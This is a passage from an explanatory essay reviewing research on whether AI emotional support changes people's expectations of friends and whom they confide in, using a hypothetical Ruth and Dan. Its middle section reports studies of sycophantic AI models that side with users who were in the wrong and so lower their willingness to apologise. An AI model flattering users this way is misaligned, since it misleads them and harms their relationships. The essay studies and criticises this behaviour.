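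Later surveys found similar but inconsistent correlations. Hefner and Wilson (2013) review earlier work, including a survey in which students who watched more dating shows were more likely to agree that dating is a game, a belief that does not really set a higher standard for relationships. In their own survey of 335 undergraduates, those who watched more romantic comedies held stronger romantic beliefs, but in a summary for the National Communication Association they describe the relationship as less robust than one might think. *Does Movie Viewing Cultivate Young People's Unrealistic Expectations About Love and Marriage?* (2015) found that young adults who preferred romantic films expected more intimacy and believed more strongly that love conquers all, but did not hold every idealised belief the researchers asked about.

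Jeremy Osborn (2012) surveyed 392 married people, whereas students who have never married can report only their standards for an imaginary spouse. The average age was 47, according to The Albion Pleiad's *Q&A with Jeremy Osborn*. He asked how much romantic television they watched and whether they believed it. One survey statement, quoted in Live Science's *Belief in TV Romances May Hurt Your Love Life*, was "Television presents romantic relationships as they really are in life". People who believed more strongly in television romance were less committed to their marriages and thought better of their alternatives to the marriage, and belief mattered more than hours of viewing.

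However, Osborn found no relationship between these viewing habits and marital satisfaction. In Thibaut and Kelley's terms, this suggests better perceived alternatives rather than a higher comparison level. *The Dating Game* (Meade, 2009) also found that, among 273 students, those who watched more dating shows saw better alternatives to their current relationship. Perhaps television romance makes people think they have many other potential partners without changing how they see their current one.

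Both surveys are correlational, and people whose commitment is already weak may find it comforting to believe television's version of relationships. Osborn told Scientific American that unrealistic expectations going into marriage are the biggest factor in divorce. His survey can't support this, because it didn't track whether people later divorced, and it didn't find that those who believed the television version were less satisfied.

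There is also some evidence that romantic stories do no harm, or even help. Kretz (2015), in *Romantic Relationships in Movies and Television*, randomly assigned 306 adults to watch a three-minute clip from a romantic film or a television series, either a comedy or a drama. The type of clip did not significantly affect how they then rated their own relationships. Those who saw the romantic films felt more envy than those who saw television, but also more hope, and people who felt more hopeful rated their relationships more highly. However, no group watched something without couples in it, so the experiment can't show how watching a love story compares with not watching one.

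Kretz also asked the same adults about their viewing habits. People who watched more romantic films or fictional television were more satisfied with their relationships, and their stronger belief in romantic ideals accounted for part of this association. If high expectations made people less satisfied, we would expect the opposite. High standards may encourage people to treat each other well, or people who are happy together may find it easy to believe in love. But earlier studies of students that Kretz reviews found less satisfaction among those who watched more television, so it is unclear whether the correlation is positive or negative.

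### Strangers with the same problem

A television character can't help with a viewer's troubles. In the 1990s, people with cancer, depression, hearing loss and many other problems began to find one another on mailing lists and on Usenet, an early system of public discussion boards. Someone could post a question at night and by morning have several answers from people who had been through the same thing.

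*Attraction to Computer-Mediated Social Support* (Joseph Walther and Shawn Boyd, 2002) surveyed people who used Usenet groups for support and found four attractions. One was social distance, because strangers do not know the user's family and a large group is likely to include someone who knows more about the problem than the user's friends do. Users also liked being anonymous and being able to get help at any hour. Finally, they liked having control over the interaction, since they could take their time over messages and stop reading whenever they wanted. An AI assistant offers all of this, but it has no personal experience of problems such as chemotherapy or hearing loss.

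People did not necessarily go to these groups because their families were unkind. The psychologists Carolyn Cutrona and Daniel Russell argued in 1990 that support works best when it matches the problem. A husband may comfort his wife well after a bad day at work but not know which hearing aid works well in a noisy restaurant. If she asks a mailing list, she may expect as much of her husband as before.

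Jeanine Turner, Jean Grube and Jennifer Meyers (2001) applied this idea to cancer mailing lists in *Developing an Optimal Match Within Online Communities*. Members took part most when they found the support on the list deep and the support from a particular person in their offline lives shallow. People may go online for support they can't get at home, but the list could also have come first and made that person's support seem shallow by comparison. A survey that asks about both kinds of support at the same time can't show which explanation is right.

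Jonathon Cummings, Lee Sproull and Sara Kiesler (2002) asked whether online support replaced offline support or added to it. In *Beyond Hearing*, they surveyed members of a mailing list for people with hearing loss. Members who had less offline support took part more, which suggests that the list made up for support they lacked. But members whose friends or family also took part reported more benefit from the list. Friends and relatives who join are probably supportive anyway, so their joining may not be what helped.

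Some people came to prefer dealing with others online. Scott Caplan (2003), in *Preference for Online Social Interaction*, defined this preference as a belief that one is safer, more confident and more comfortable with people online than face to face. He surveyed 386 undergraduates and found that the preference was more common among those who were lonely or depressed. Those with a stronger preference also reported more problems from their internet use. Jae Eun Chung (2013) studied the same preference in online support groups and found that members less satisfied with their offline support preferred interacting online more strongly.

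Both studies are correlational and measured preference. The most likely explanation is that people whose friends and family let them down, or who find conversation frightening, come to like the alternative without any change in their standards. The surveys don't rule out the possibility that months of thoughtful replies from fellow patients taught them to want more.

Support groups may even have lowered some people's standards. Members describe their husbands, mothers and friends, so a newcomer learns how other people's families and friends behave. If a dozen posts complain of husbands who talk with their backs turned, she may decide that hers is no worse than average. Festinger would expect this comparison to influence her more than a comparison with a television couple, because the other members are in the same position as she is.

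### How the verdict on the internet changed

The early internet raised a broader fear, that time online would take away from time with friends and family. Researchers call this displacement. *Internet Paradox* (1998), by Robert Kraut and colleagues, gave the fear credibility. They gave families in Pittsburgh computers and internet access and followed 169 people in 73 households during their first one or two years online. Heavier internet users talked less with others in their household, their social circles shrank slightly, and they became lonelier and more depressed.

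This was stronger evidence than a single survey because the researchers measured people before and after, so they could check that the heavier users had not been lonelier from the start. But they did not randomly assign people to use the internet more or less, so something else, such as a teenager falling out with his friends, could have increased both his loneliness and his time online.

In *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002), Kraut and colleagues reported that most of the harms had disappeared among 208 people from the original study. They also followed a new sample of 406 people who had recently bought a computer or a television. In this group, heavier internet use generally went with more social involvement and better well-being. The benefits were greater for extraverts and for people who already had plenty of support. Introverts and people with little support tended to do worse with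 heavier use.

Perhaps the people in the original study had become more skilled at using the internet, or the novelty had worn off. The internet had also changed. In 1995 few people had relatives online, so they often spent their evenings on the internet with strangers or alone. A few years later, much of their family was online too. Concluding from the first study that the internet makes people lonely would have been a mistake, and judging AI from its first few years may be equally hasty.

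This comparison is less reassuring than it seems, because the internet probably became good for people's friendships largely by putting them in touch with their friends. More people using ChatGPT won't make it a way for Ruth to talk to Dan. An assistant can help her write to him or encourage her to call, but she can also have a long and satisfying conversation with it that involves nobody else. The difference between extraverts and introverts may apply better to AI. A small average effect could hide a benefit for people with many friends and a harm for people with few.

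### What AI changes

Media figures don't reply to each member of their audience. Ruth may love a podcaster's warmth, but he has never mentioned her sister, so she has little reason to compare his understanding of the quarrel with Dan's. ChatGPT responds to what Ruth tells it. *Loneliness to consumption intention*, a study of companion apps, argues that real-time, personal replies may strengthen users' sense that the relationship goes both ways. If so, research on television could underestimate how easily AI support becomes a standard for judging friends.

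In one respect, though, television should affect standards more, because it shows people looking after each other. A viewer who watches a fictional friend drive across town at midnight to help someone can wonder why her own friends don't do that. An assistant only shows what an assistant can do, so unless Ruth puts it in the same category as her friends, she can't learn from its patience how patient a friend ought to be.

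Members of a support group do answer, but only when they are awake, and they get tired of the same complaint and sometimes need help themselves. A member who stays is likely to comfort other people too, which shows her how much effort a thoughtful reply takes. Helping may also be good for her. The social scientist Frank Riessman proposed in 1965 that people in self-help groups benefit from helping others, partly because it makes them feel useful.

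An AI assistant answers Ruth at length, and she never has to reply, ask how it is doing, or say goodnight before she closes the laptop. After months of this, she might still like Dan's replies as much as ever but begin to resent the hour she spends listening to him in return.

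## How AI support compares with human support when people receive it

Whether AI support raises or lowers Ruth's standard for Dan depends on how good that support is. Psychologists have run many experiments comparing AI and human replies to people in difficulty, and the AI replies usually get higher ratings. But strangers wrote nearly all of the human replies, so the results are weaker evidence about how AI support compares with Dan's than they seem.

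### What an assistant does differently

An assistant's most obvious advantage over a friend is that it is always available. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) compares AI companions with other things people get attached to, including pets, celebrities and other people. Unlike people, AI companions are available on demand and do not judge.

Many people would rather wait for a person than get an immediate reply from AI, which limits the value of AI's speed. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) gave participants a choice between an immediate AI reply and a later human one. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, many chose to wait, some just so that a person would read what they had written, even without replying. Those who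 chose AI mainly wanted speed or were curious. An immediate answer is useful to someone who wants help with what to text her sister, but not much use to someone who wants another person to know what happened.

AI has a clearer advantage in that people fear its judgement less. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,894 people to recall a recent emotional experience and predict how it would feel to tell an AI or another participant about it. On seven-point scales, they expected the other participant to be 1.3 points more judgemental than the AI, but also 0.8 points more supportive. These predictions were about strangers. Ruth might fear Dan's judgement more, because she will have to face him again, or less, because he has already seen her at her worst.

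Ruth also doesn't owe an assistant anything afterwards. In *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* (2025), a 20-year-old man said he opened up to ChatGPT about his father's death partly because "I didn't feel I was being a burden". The experiments probably understate this advantage, since their participants didn't owe anything to the people who replied to them either.

Finally, an assistant is as warm at the end of a bad week as at the start. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared 3,265 replies from six AI models with 1,290 from people. They sorted the language into ten tactics, such as paraphrasing the problem and validating a feeling, and found that the AI replies mostly followed one well-liked formula. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist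 Mark Thornton says he thinks the formula is good because a model blends countless people's attempts at comfort, which removes the clumsy parts. Similarly, when hundreds of people at a fair in 1906 guessed an animal's weight, the average was closer than most of the individual guesses.

A formula is easier to notice after many messages than after one. Most of the experiments showed participants only a few replies, so these studies would have missed the kind of decline in appeal that Kirk and colleagues found over four weeks.

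### Whose replies the AI replies beat

In an early experiment, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a difficult situation and then sent them a reply. They varied whether an AI or an untrained person wrote the reply, and which of the two they named as its author (Neuroscience News, *AI vs. Human Empathy*). People felt more heard when an AI had written the reply, but also when they believed a person had. When the labels were accurate, the two effects roughly cancelled out.

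Later researchers have mostly confirmed both effects. Desmond Ong, Amit Goldenberg, Michael Inzlicht and Anat Perry review this research in *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026). Shi and colleagues cite Ong and colleagues' meta-analytic estimate that AI has an advantage of d = 0.55 in short empathic messages. At that size, a random AI reply would get a higher rating than a random human one about 65% of the time. However, most participants in these studies did not know who had written the reply and could not choose whom to hear from.

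*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which a total of 556 people read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one human and one AI reply. For the first two experiments, ten online participants wrote replies, and the researchers used only those of the five most compassionate writers. For the other two, five trained volunteers from a Toronto crisis line wrote the human replies. GPT-4 wrote the AI replies, and the researchers used them without picking out the best.

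The AI replies still scored higher for compassion in the first experiment, at 4.08 out of 5 compared with 3.50 for the human replies. Readers who did not know the source preferred the AI reply to the crisis volunteer's 74% of the time, and those who did know preferred it 62% of the time. The volunteers' replies were no better than those of the selected online participants. That may be because the volunteers were trained for telephone calls, where tone of voice and well-timed silence matter a lot.

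AI also came out as more empathic than healthcare professionals in 13 of the 15 studies reviewed in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025), according to AusDoc's *We’ve built a system where AI provides the empathy*. These studies compared written replies too. In one of the best known, the human replies came from physicians answering strangers' questions on Reddit, and the AI replies were much longer.

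Longer replies probably explain part of AI's advantage. When Shi and colleagues had people chat for five minutes with an AI or another participant, the AI wrote 57 words per turn and the human listeners wrote 15, although both had the same instructions to be supportive. People also wrote more to the AI (29 words per turn) than to the human listeners (21). A listener who types slowly may seem less interested. But lack of effort probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which paying people to write better replies did not narrow it.

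None of these writers was a friend of the person they were replying to. The experiments are good evidence that ChatGPT writes a more comforting paragraph than most strangers would, including some with training. The researchers did not test whether Ruth would find its paragraph more comforting than Dan's.

### What a human label adds to the same words

In nine studies with 6,282 participants, Rubin and colleagues had AI write every reply but told some participants that the replies came from a person and others that they came from AI. Participants who were told a person wrote the replies found them more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. Within this group, those who suspected that the person had used AI found the replies less empathic.

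Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the study with a newer model. Participants described an emotional experience, waited 60 seconds, and then read a reply that they were told came from either an AI or another person. AI wrote all the replies. Participants rated replies lower when they were labelled as AI, with an effect of d = 0.34 in the original study and d = 0.47 among Zhao's 272 participants, but in the replication these replies still averaged more than 8 out of 10 for empathy.

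The label mattered when replies expressed shared feeling or concern, but made almost no difference when they mainly showed understanding. People therefore seem willing to believe that ChatGPT has understood what happened to them, but less willing to believe that it cares. Some find its attempts at empathy irritating. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* (2026), one user complained that "the whole mimicking empathy is annoying", while another called a message "kind" despite knowing that it was automated.

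The last experiment by Ovsyannikova and colleagues seems to contradict this. Every reader knew which replies came from AI, yet the AI replies still scored higher than the human ones, with the largest gap in caring (3.24 against 2.69 out of 5) and a smaller one in understanding (3.23 against 2.99). But these readers were judging messages to somebody else, and the questions asked whether a message expressed concern or offered support, so they could agree that it did without feeling that anyone cared about them.

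### Choosing people but rating AI higher

In everyday life people usually know whether they are talking to a person, and they can often choose. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) gave participants that choice in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. In the first three studies, participants imagined a situation, such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died in his sleep. They then picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", read a reply that actually came from that source, and rated it on seven-point scales.

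| Study | Situation | Who wrote the human replies | How often people chose a human | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imagined | Five undergraduate research assistants | 57% | 0.89 points |
| 2 | Imagined | Five undergraduate research assistants | 58% | 0.84 points |
| 3 | Imagined | Selected online participants and crisis responders | 62% | 0.21 points |
| 4 | Participant's own | Online participants, one for each recipient | 58% | 0.26 points |

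The last column gives overall quality in the first study and how heard people felt in the others. Participants had a modest preference for hearing from a human, but they rated AI replies higher when they chose them. In the first and fourth studies, about a quarter of participants chose AI most of the time.

AI's lead was much smaller when the human replies were better. The undergraduates had each written 40 replies to imaginary people, which would make it hard for anyone to stay sympathetic. The third study used some of the best human replies from Ovsyannikova and colleagues' experiments, and AI led those by only a fifth of a point. If Dan is good at this sort of message, ChatGPT may have little or no advantage over him, even in the writing.

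The fourth study is the most realistic because participants described real events from their lives and got replies written for them. But each participant's human and AI replies were about different events. Someone might want a person's reply about her divorce and an AI's about a dull meeting, and the meeting is easier to respond to well. Shi and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning partners at random, and found that AI did better only among people who had chosen it.

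### What ratings of a message miss

When Dan gets out of bed to answer Ruth, she learns that she matters to him. She doesn't learn this from ChatGPT's reply, because ChatGPT would have answered anyone. Wenger and colleagues found some evidence that people care about effort. In their second study, each extra point of perceived effort was associated with feeling 1.09 points more heard after a human reply, but only 0.72 points more after an AI reply.

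Oddly, participants also thought that the AI replies had taken more effort. They may have been judging how much effort a person would have needed to write the same words, since a stranger's message offers little other evidence of effort. Ruth knows that Dan has a new baby and a shift at six, so two lines from him at midnight may mean more to her than three careful paragraphs from ChatGPT.

The experiments also excluded shared history, because everyone who wrote a reply knew only the same short description of the person. Dan might know that Ruth and her sister quarrel every year around the anniversary of their mother's death. Ruth may not have noticed this herself, in which case she couldn't have told an assistant about it. And if Dan writes "I'm here for you", Ruth can ask him to come round on Saturday, which she couldn't ask of a research assistant who wrote the same words.

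Results are more mixed when studies measure something other than message ratings. De Freitas describes an experiment in which texting a randomly assigned human peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did. The human pairs had briefly met in person, which may have helped them, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. In another experiment, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger.

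De Freitas also reports one of the few comparisons with people the participants already knew. Replika users said they felt closer to their AI companion than to their close friends or anyone else except a family member. People who feel close to an AI are more likely to keep using Replika, so this doesn't show that the app caused the closeness. ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship they were asked about, which suggests that most of them feel less close to it than to a colleague, even if it writes well enough to outscore a crisis volunteer.

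### Being understood and being agreed with

A friend may also tell Ruth that she was wrong. She probably won't enjoy hearing that at midnight, so an assistant that never says it may seem more supportive.

Attunement means understanding what happened to someone and what it meant to them, and fitting the reply to that, while agreement means endorsing their account or what they did. Suppose Ruth hung up on her sister after a remark about money. The reply "You were right to hang up, you deserve respect" agrees with her, but it would fit almost any quarrel. "You paid for the whole weekend and then she called you mean, so of course it stung. She may think you don't want to make up, though" is attuned to her without taking her side.

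Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and the community votes on who was in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had voted against the writer, and the models still sided with the writer 51% of the time. In one example reported by The Decoder, someone had hung rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The top human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the writer's "intention to clean up".

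All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current assistants may agree with users less. The human responses came from strangers on Reddit, who have no reason to be loyal to the person asking. Friends probably take each other's side more often than those strangers do, and nobody has measured whether ChatGPT agrees with Ruth more than Dan would.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test how this agreement affects people. In two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or took the community's view. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic AI. Participants then said how right they thought they were and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

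| Experiment | Belief in being right, sycophantic compared with non-sycophantic | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, human or AI label | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, presumably because people already had firm views about their own quarrels. The live chat result is still the most relevant, because one short conversation about a real relationship had an effect. In an interview with WYSU (2026), Myra Cheng said that people who get this affirmation are less likely to consider the other person's perspective.

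Cheng and colleagues compared sycophantic AI replies with non-sycophantic ones, so some of the difference in people's willingness to apologise may come from the non-sycophantic AI making them more willing than they would have been on their own. The study also measured people's intentions and did not check who later apologised.

In the first experiment, half the replies had a friendly, human-like style and half had a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. An assistant could therefore be warm towards Ruth without making her more stubborn, as long as it didn't also tell her she was right. The experiment did not test attunement, because a reply can be friendly and still miss the point.

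In the second experiment, labeling replies as human or AI made no significant difference to these outcomes either. Rubin and colleagues found that the label changes how cared for people feel. But knowing that a reply came from AI doesn't seem to protect people from being swayed by it. People who thought their adviser was objective were swayed more. Ruth knows that Dan is on her side and can allow for that, but she may think ChatGPT is neutral.

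Some users try to correct for the AI's flattery. In *A bridge, not a destination* (2026), a study of YouTube comments about AI and therapy, one regular user described responding to the AI's compliments by asking, "Or are you just massaging my ego?" Another asked it to argue both sides. But participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments generally rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again.

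This makes high ratings for AI support harder to interpret. Ovsyannikova and colleagues counted agreeing with the person as part of validation, one of the three parts of responsiveness in their last experiment. Agreement can't explain much of why AI is rated higher when someone's father has died, since there is nobody to side with. But in a quarrel like Ruth's, an assistant may get a high rating partly for understanding her and partly for taking her side against her sister.

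## How talking to AI changes whom people turn to next

The simplest way a good conversation with ChatGPT could affect someone's friends and family is by changing whom that person turns to the next time they are upset. Shi and colleagues tested this in online experiments, where people chatted for five minutes with either an AI or a stranger and then said whom they would choose next time. They also worked with OpenAI on a trial in which people talked to ChatGPT every day for four weeks. In both, people who had talked to an AI about personal matters were more willing to choose an AI than people in the comparison group, but in the online experiments the difference came mostly from a change in the comparison group.

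### Five minutes with an AI or a stranger

Shi and colleagues asked participants to predict how it would feel to tell an AI or another participant about a recent emotional experience, and which they would prefer. One study, of 229 people, ended with these questions. In two further studies, with 944 people in the final analysis, the researchers then randomly assigned each person to an AI or a human listener, regardless of their preference. The AI was GPT-4o in one study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Everyone knew whether their listener was an AI or a human.

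Most people wanted the AI in the first study (76%), the second (70%) and the third (63%). But in Wenger and colleagues' card experiments, people chose a human most of the time. Shi and colleagues suggest that a live conversation makes people think harder about being judged than a single exchange of messages does.

People who chose AI and people who chose a human had different expectations. Those who chose a human expected the human to be 2.2 points more supportive than the AI on a seven-point scale, and no more judgemental. Those who chose AI expected only slightly more support from the human, but they thought the human would be 1.9 points more judgemental. Most of them probably thought AI would comfort them about as well as a stranger would, without the risk of embarrassment.

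These preferences also affected how people rated the chat. Participants who had wanted AI and got it were 1.2 to 1.3 points more satisfied than those who talked to a human, and found their partner 0.7 to 0.8 points more empathic. Among participants who had wanted a human, those who got AI did not find it significantly more empathic or enjoyable than a human. An AI model scored the AI's messages in the transcripts as equally empathic whichever partner participants had wanted, so the difference probably lay in how participants read them.

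Participants who got AI against their wishes were still about half a point more satisfied than those who talked to a human, so Shi and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that AI support is better only when people choose it. The researchers also did not randomly assign people's preferences, so those who choose AI may just be those who already like it. If so, persuading a reluctant person to choose ChatGPT would not make them enjoy it more.

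Participants who talked to an AI found it 1.07 points more emotionally supportive than they had predicted (d = 0.91). This d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of individual changes, so it is not directly comparable with the between-group differences in earlier sections. After the chat, even participants who had wanted a human rated the AI's support about as highly as those who favored AI had predicted at the start.

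Participants found human listeners 1.23 points less judgemental than they had feared (d = 1.02), a bigger change than either of those for AI. They did not find the listeners more supportive than expected, and those who had wanted a human got 0.7 points less support than they had hoped for. This is not very surprising, since the listeners were strangers who wrote about 15 words at a time.

In the report's terms, these are changes in prediction, or close to it. The later questions were about the chat that had just ended. Someone who felt understood by an AI today will probably predict that it can understand her tomorrow, but Shi and colleagues did not ask about that directly.

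### Which conversation changed people's minds

After the chat, participants said whether they would rather discuss their next significant emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. Of those who had just talked to an AI, 70.1% chose AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Most people in both groups had wanted AI from the start, so the gap does not show that five minutes with an AI changed many people's minds.

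Based on the paper's counts, 358 of the 529 people in the AI group had first chosen AI, as had 258 of the 415 in the human group.

| Whom participants talked to | Chose AI before the chat | Chose AI for next time | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI | 67.7% | 70.1% | +2.4 points |
| A human stranger | 62.2% | 45.5% | −16.7 points |

The final gap between the groups is 24.6 percentage points. Of these, 5.5 existed before the conversations, 2.4 came from the AI group moving towards AI, and 16.7 came from the human group moving towards humans. About 13 more people in the AI group favoured AI after the conversations, while about 69 fewer did in the human group. Most of the effect therefore came from people viewing strangers more favourably after talking to one.

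The calculation has some weaknesses. The first question offered "another participant" for the experience people had just described, while the second offered "a human stranger" for a future one. There was also no comparison group that talked to nobody. If answers would have drifted towards humans anyway, the AI chat's effect was larger than 2.4 points, because it also offset that drift. But it seems more likely that the word "stranger" put people off choosing humans, in which case the effect was even smaller.

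People in the AI group may also have shifted in both directions, leaving only a small net change. Among participants who had first wanted a human, those assigned to AI were significantly more likely to choose AI next time than those assigned to a human. Some people who were wary of AI may well have changed their minds, while some who favored it were disappointed.

Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the 5.5-point one at the start about one time in thirteen. The assignment was also not perfectly random, since the software switched people to AI if no human partner turned up within three minutes. Shi and colleagues excluded more human chats than AI chats because partners dropped out, had technical problems or barely wrote anything. The analysis therefore included only the human conversations that had worked, although the researchers found much the same results when they included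 everyone who had talked to their assigned partner.

If the calculation is roughly right, an assistant could affect Ruth's friendships even if it doesn't impress her much. Many participants avoided talking to a human because they feared judgement, and five minutes of talking to one reduced that fear. Someone who can always turn to ChatGPT may have fewer conversations in which she would learn that people are kinder than she expects. But Ruth has already had plenty of those conversations with Dan, so this should affect her willingness to confide in a new colleague more than her willingness to confide in him.

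Participants gave their second answer minutes after the chat, while it was still fresh. Shi and colleagues also wondered whether some people who hadn't got the partner they asked for then asked for the one they didn't want, hoping to get the other. The longer trial avoids at least the timing problem.

### A month of daily conversations

In the trial with OpenAI, 981 American adults talked to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. They also varied whether people typed or spoke, and whether the AI's voice was neutral or expressive. ChatGPT had no special instructions to provide emotional support, but such support accounted for 43% of conversations in the personal group, compared with 10% in the open-ended group and almost none in the non-personal group.

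On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose for "venting/talking about personal issues". They could tick one or more of a chatbot, a human online, a human in person or no preference. Shi and colleagues combined the two human options and analysed the choice of a human separately from the choice of a chatbot.

| Assigned topic | Chose a chatbot, day 1 | Day 28 | Chose a human, day 1 | Day 28 |
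|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

In the personal group, the rate of choosing a chatbot rose by 11.6 percentage points and the rate of choosing a human fell by 10.3. Relative to where they started, the first rose by more than a third and the second fell by an eighth. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, by Shi and colleagues, gives the changes as "11.6%" and "10.3%", but they are differences between percentages. The non-personal group hardly changed. That group also used ChatGPT daily, so the result probably comes from something about personal conversation rather than familiarity with the software.

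The open-ended group is the closest to ordinary use. Only a tenth of its conversations were about emotional support, yet its participants' tendency to choose a chatbot rose nearly as much as the personal group's. This fits the idea that people discover AI support while doing something else. However, their tendency to choose a human did not fall significantly more than the non-personal group's.

At the end, the personal group's two percentages add up to 115.5%, so at least 15.5% of its members must have ticked both a human and a chatbot. The chatbots' gains in the table did not necessarily come from people who stopped choosing humans. Someone who ticked a human on day 1 and both on day 28 added an option without giving one up. Someone who moved from a human to "no preference" counts as a loss for humans but not as a gain for chatbots. After a month of daily personal conversations with ChatGPT,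 72% still chose a human.

This was also much higher than the share choosing a human in the online studies. One likely reason is that the trial's question did not specify a stranger, so participants could think of a friend, a partner or a therapist. That makes the trial more relevant to Ruth and Dan, but we can't tell which people the participants had in mind, so someone who stopped choosing "human" may have become less interested in talking to strangers on Reddit or to her husband.

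#### How far to trust the difference between the groups

The groups differed on day 1 despite random assignment. In the personal group, 31.6% already chose a chatbot, compared with 20.2% in the non-personal group. This 11.4-point gap is about as large as the later rise. If the groups were roughly equal in size, chance alone would produce a gap this large well under 1% of the time.

Dropout is a possible explanation. Of 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 were left after the researchers removed those who missed surveys, skipped daily tasks or used the chatbot too little. People who disliked telling a machine about their troubles would have had more reason to quit the personal group, leaving those keener on AI. Dropout could also exaggerate the rise, since people who found the conversations useless may not have stayed until day 28.

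Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's first answers and still found a clear difference between the groups. The odds of choosing a chatbot at the end were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group. Odds are the share who chose it divided by the share who didn't, so this does not mean that three times as many people chose it. The odds of choosing a human were a little over half as high in the personal group. The adjustment accounts for the different starting points, but not for people who left because the conversations were going badly.

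The researchers also found that people were more likely to choose a chatbot at the end if their AI had more often validated their feelings, expressed affection or shown empathy, and if they had shared more problems or sought more support. The AI's empathy was the strongest predictor of no longer choosing a human. Twelve of the 13 behaviours they examined followed the same pattern, even the AI's suggestions of support resources.

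Almost every factor predicts preference, so it is hard to say that any one of them caused it. Someone who likes talking to ChatGPT will tell it more, and a person who describes a painful divorce will get more empathy than one who describes a dull week. The researchers randomly assigned the topic but not how much empathy the AI showed, so the evidence that personal conversation changes preference is stronger than the evidence about which part of the conversation is responsible.

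These results don't measure the standard people hold their friends to. The online studies measured people's predictions about an AI or a stranger, their satisfaction with one chat, and their preference for next time. The trial's question measured only preference.

### Whether behaviour follows preference

Shi and colleagues did not track whom participants turned to in their daily lives, but the trial with OpenAI asked participants about loneliness and social life. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the assigned topic and mode made no significant difference to how lonely people felt or how much they socialised. The personal group had become more willing to confide in a chatbot, but they did not socialise noticeably less than the non-personal group. Four weeks may be too short for a new preference to affect how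 much people socialise, or the preference may have little effect on it.

Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. In AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* (2025), Cathy Fang said it was still unclear whether heavier use makes people lonely or lonely people use chatbots more. She also said future studies could benefit from a comparison group without AI, which this trial lacked.

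Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, ran a large trial in France. They asked some participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The daily conversations made people lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, and they ate more dinners alone. They also spent less time in person with friends and family, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, which gives the number of participants as 12,365.

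Fréget and colleagues' analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), allowed for the possibility that people would come to value AI more without replacing human contact. The dinners suggest that some contact was lost. They are better evidence about behaviour than a ticked box, but they are still self-reported, and a trial this large can detect effects too small for anyone to notice in their own life. They also don't show that a changed preference was responsible. Fréget told Osmonbekov that AI conversations may sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, which could keep someone at home even if they would still rather talk to a friend.

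UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes another experiment, in which students texted another student, texted a chatbot or kept a journal. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Yet students with a human partner were the most likely to keep up the routine after the study ended, followed by those with the chatbot and then those with a journal.

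If using AI strongly drew people back to it, the chatbot group should have been keen to continue. But students may have kept texting a human partner out of politeness or because they were becoming friends, and those who stopped using the study's chatbot could have kept confiding in ChatGPT. Still, like the online chats with strangers, the result suggests that a good experience with a person also brings people back.

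### Whether this is path dependence

Shi and colleagues describe these changes as path dependence. In its strong sense, the term means that early choices make it easier to continue in the same direction and harder to switch, so where someone ends up depends on where she happened to start. In their example, a person tells a colleague about a personal struggle and gets a warm response. She goes back to that colleague and gradually stops confiding in others.

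A simple model shows how turning to AI once can make a person more likely to turn to it again. An urn holds one ball marked "ChatGPT" and one marked "Dan." Whenever Ruth is upset, she draws a ball at random, turns to the supporter it names, and puts it back with another of the same kind. If she draws ChatGPT first, her chance of drawing it again is 2/3, and if she draws it twice in a row, her chance the third time is 3/4. Two people who start with identical urns can end up with very different habits because the first few draws matter most.

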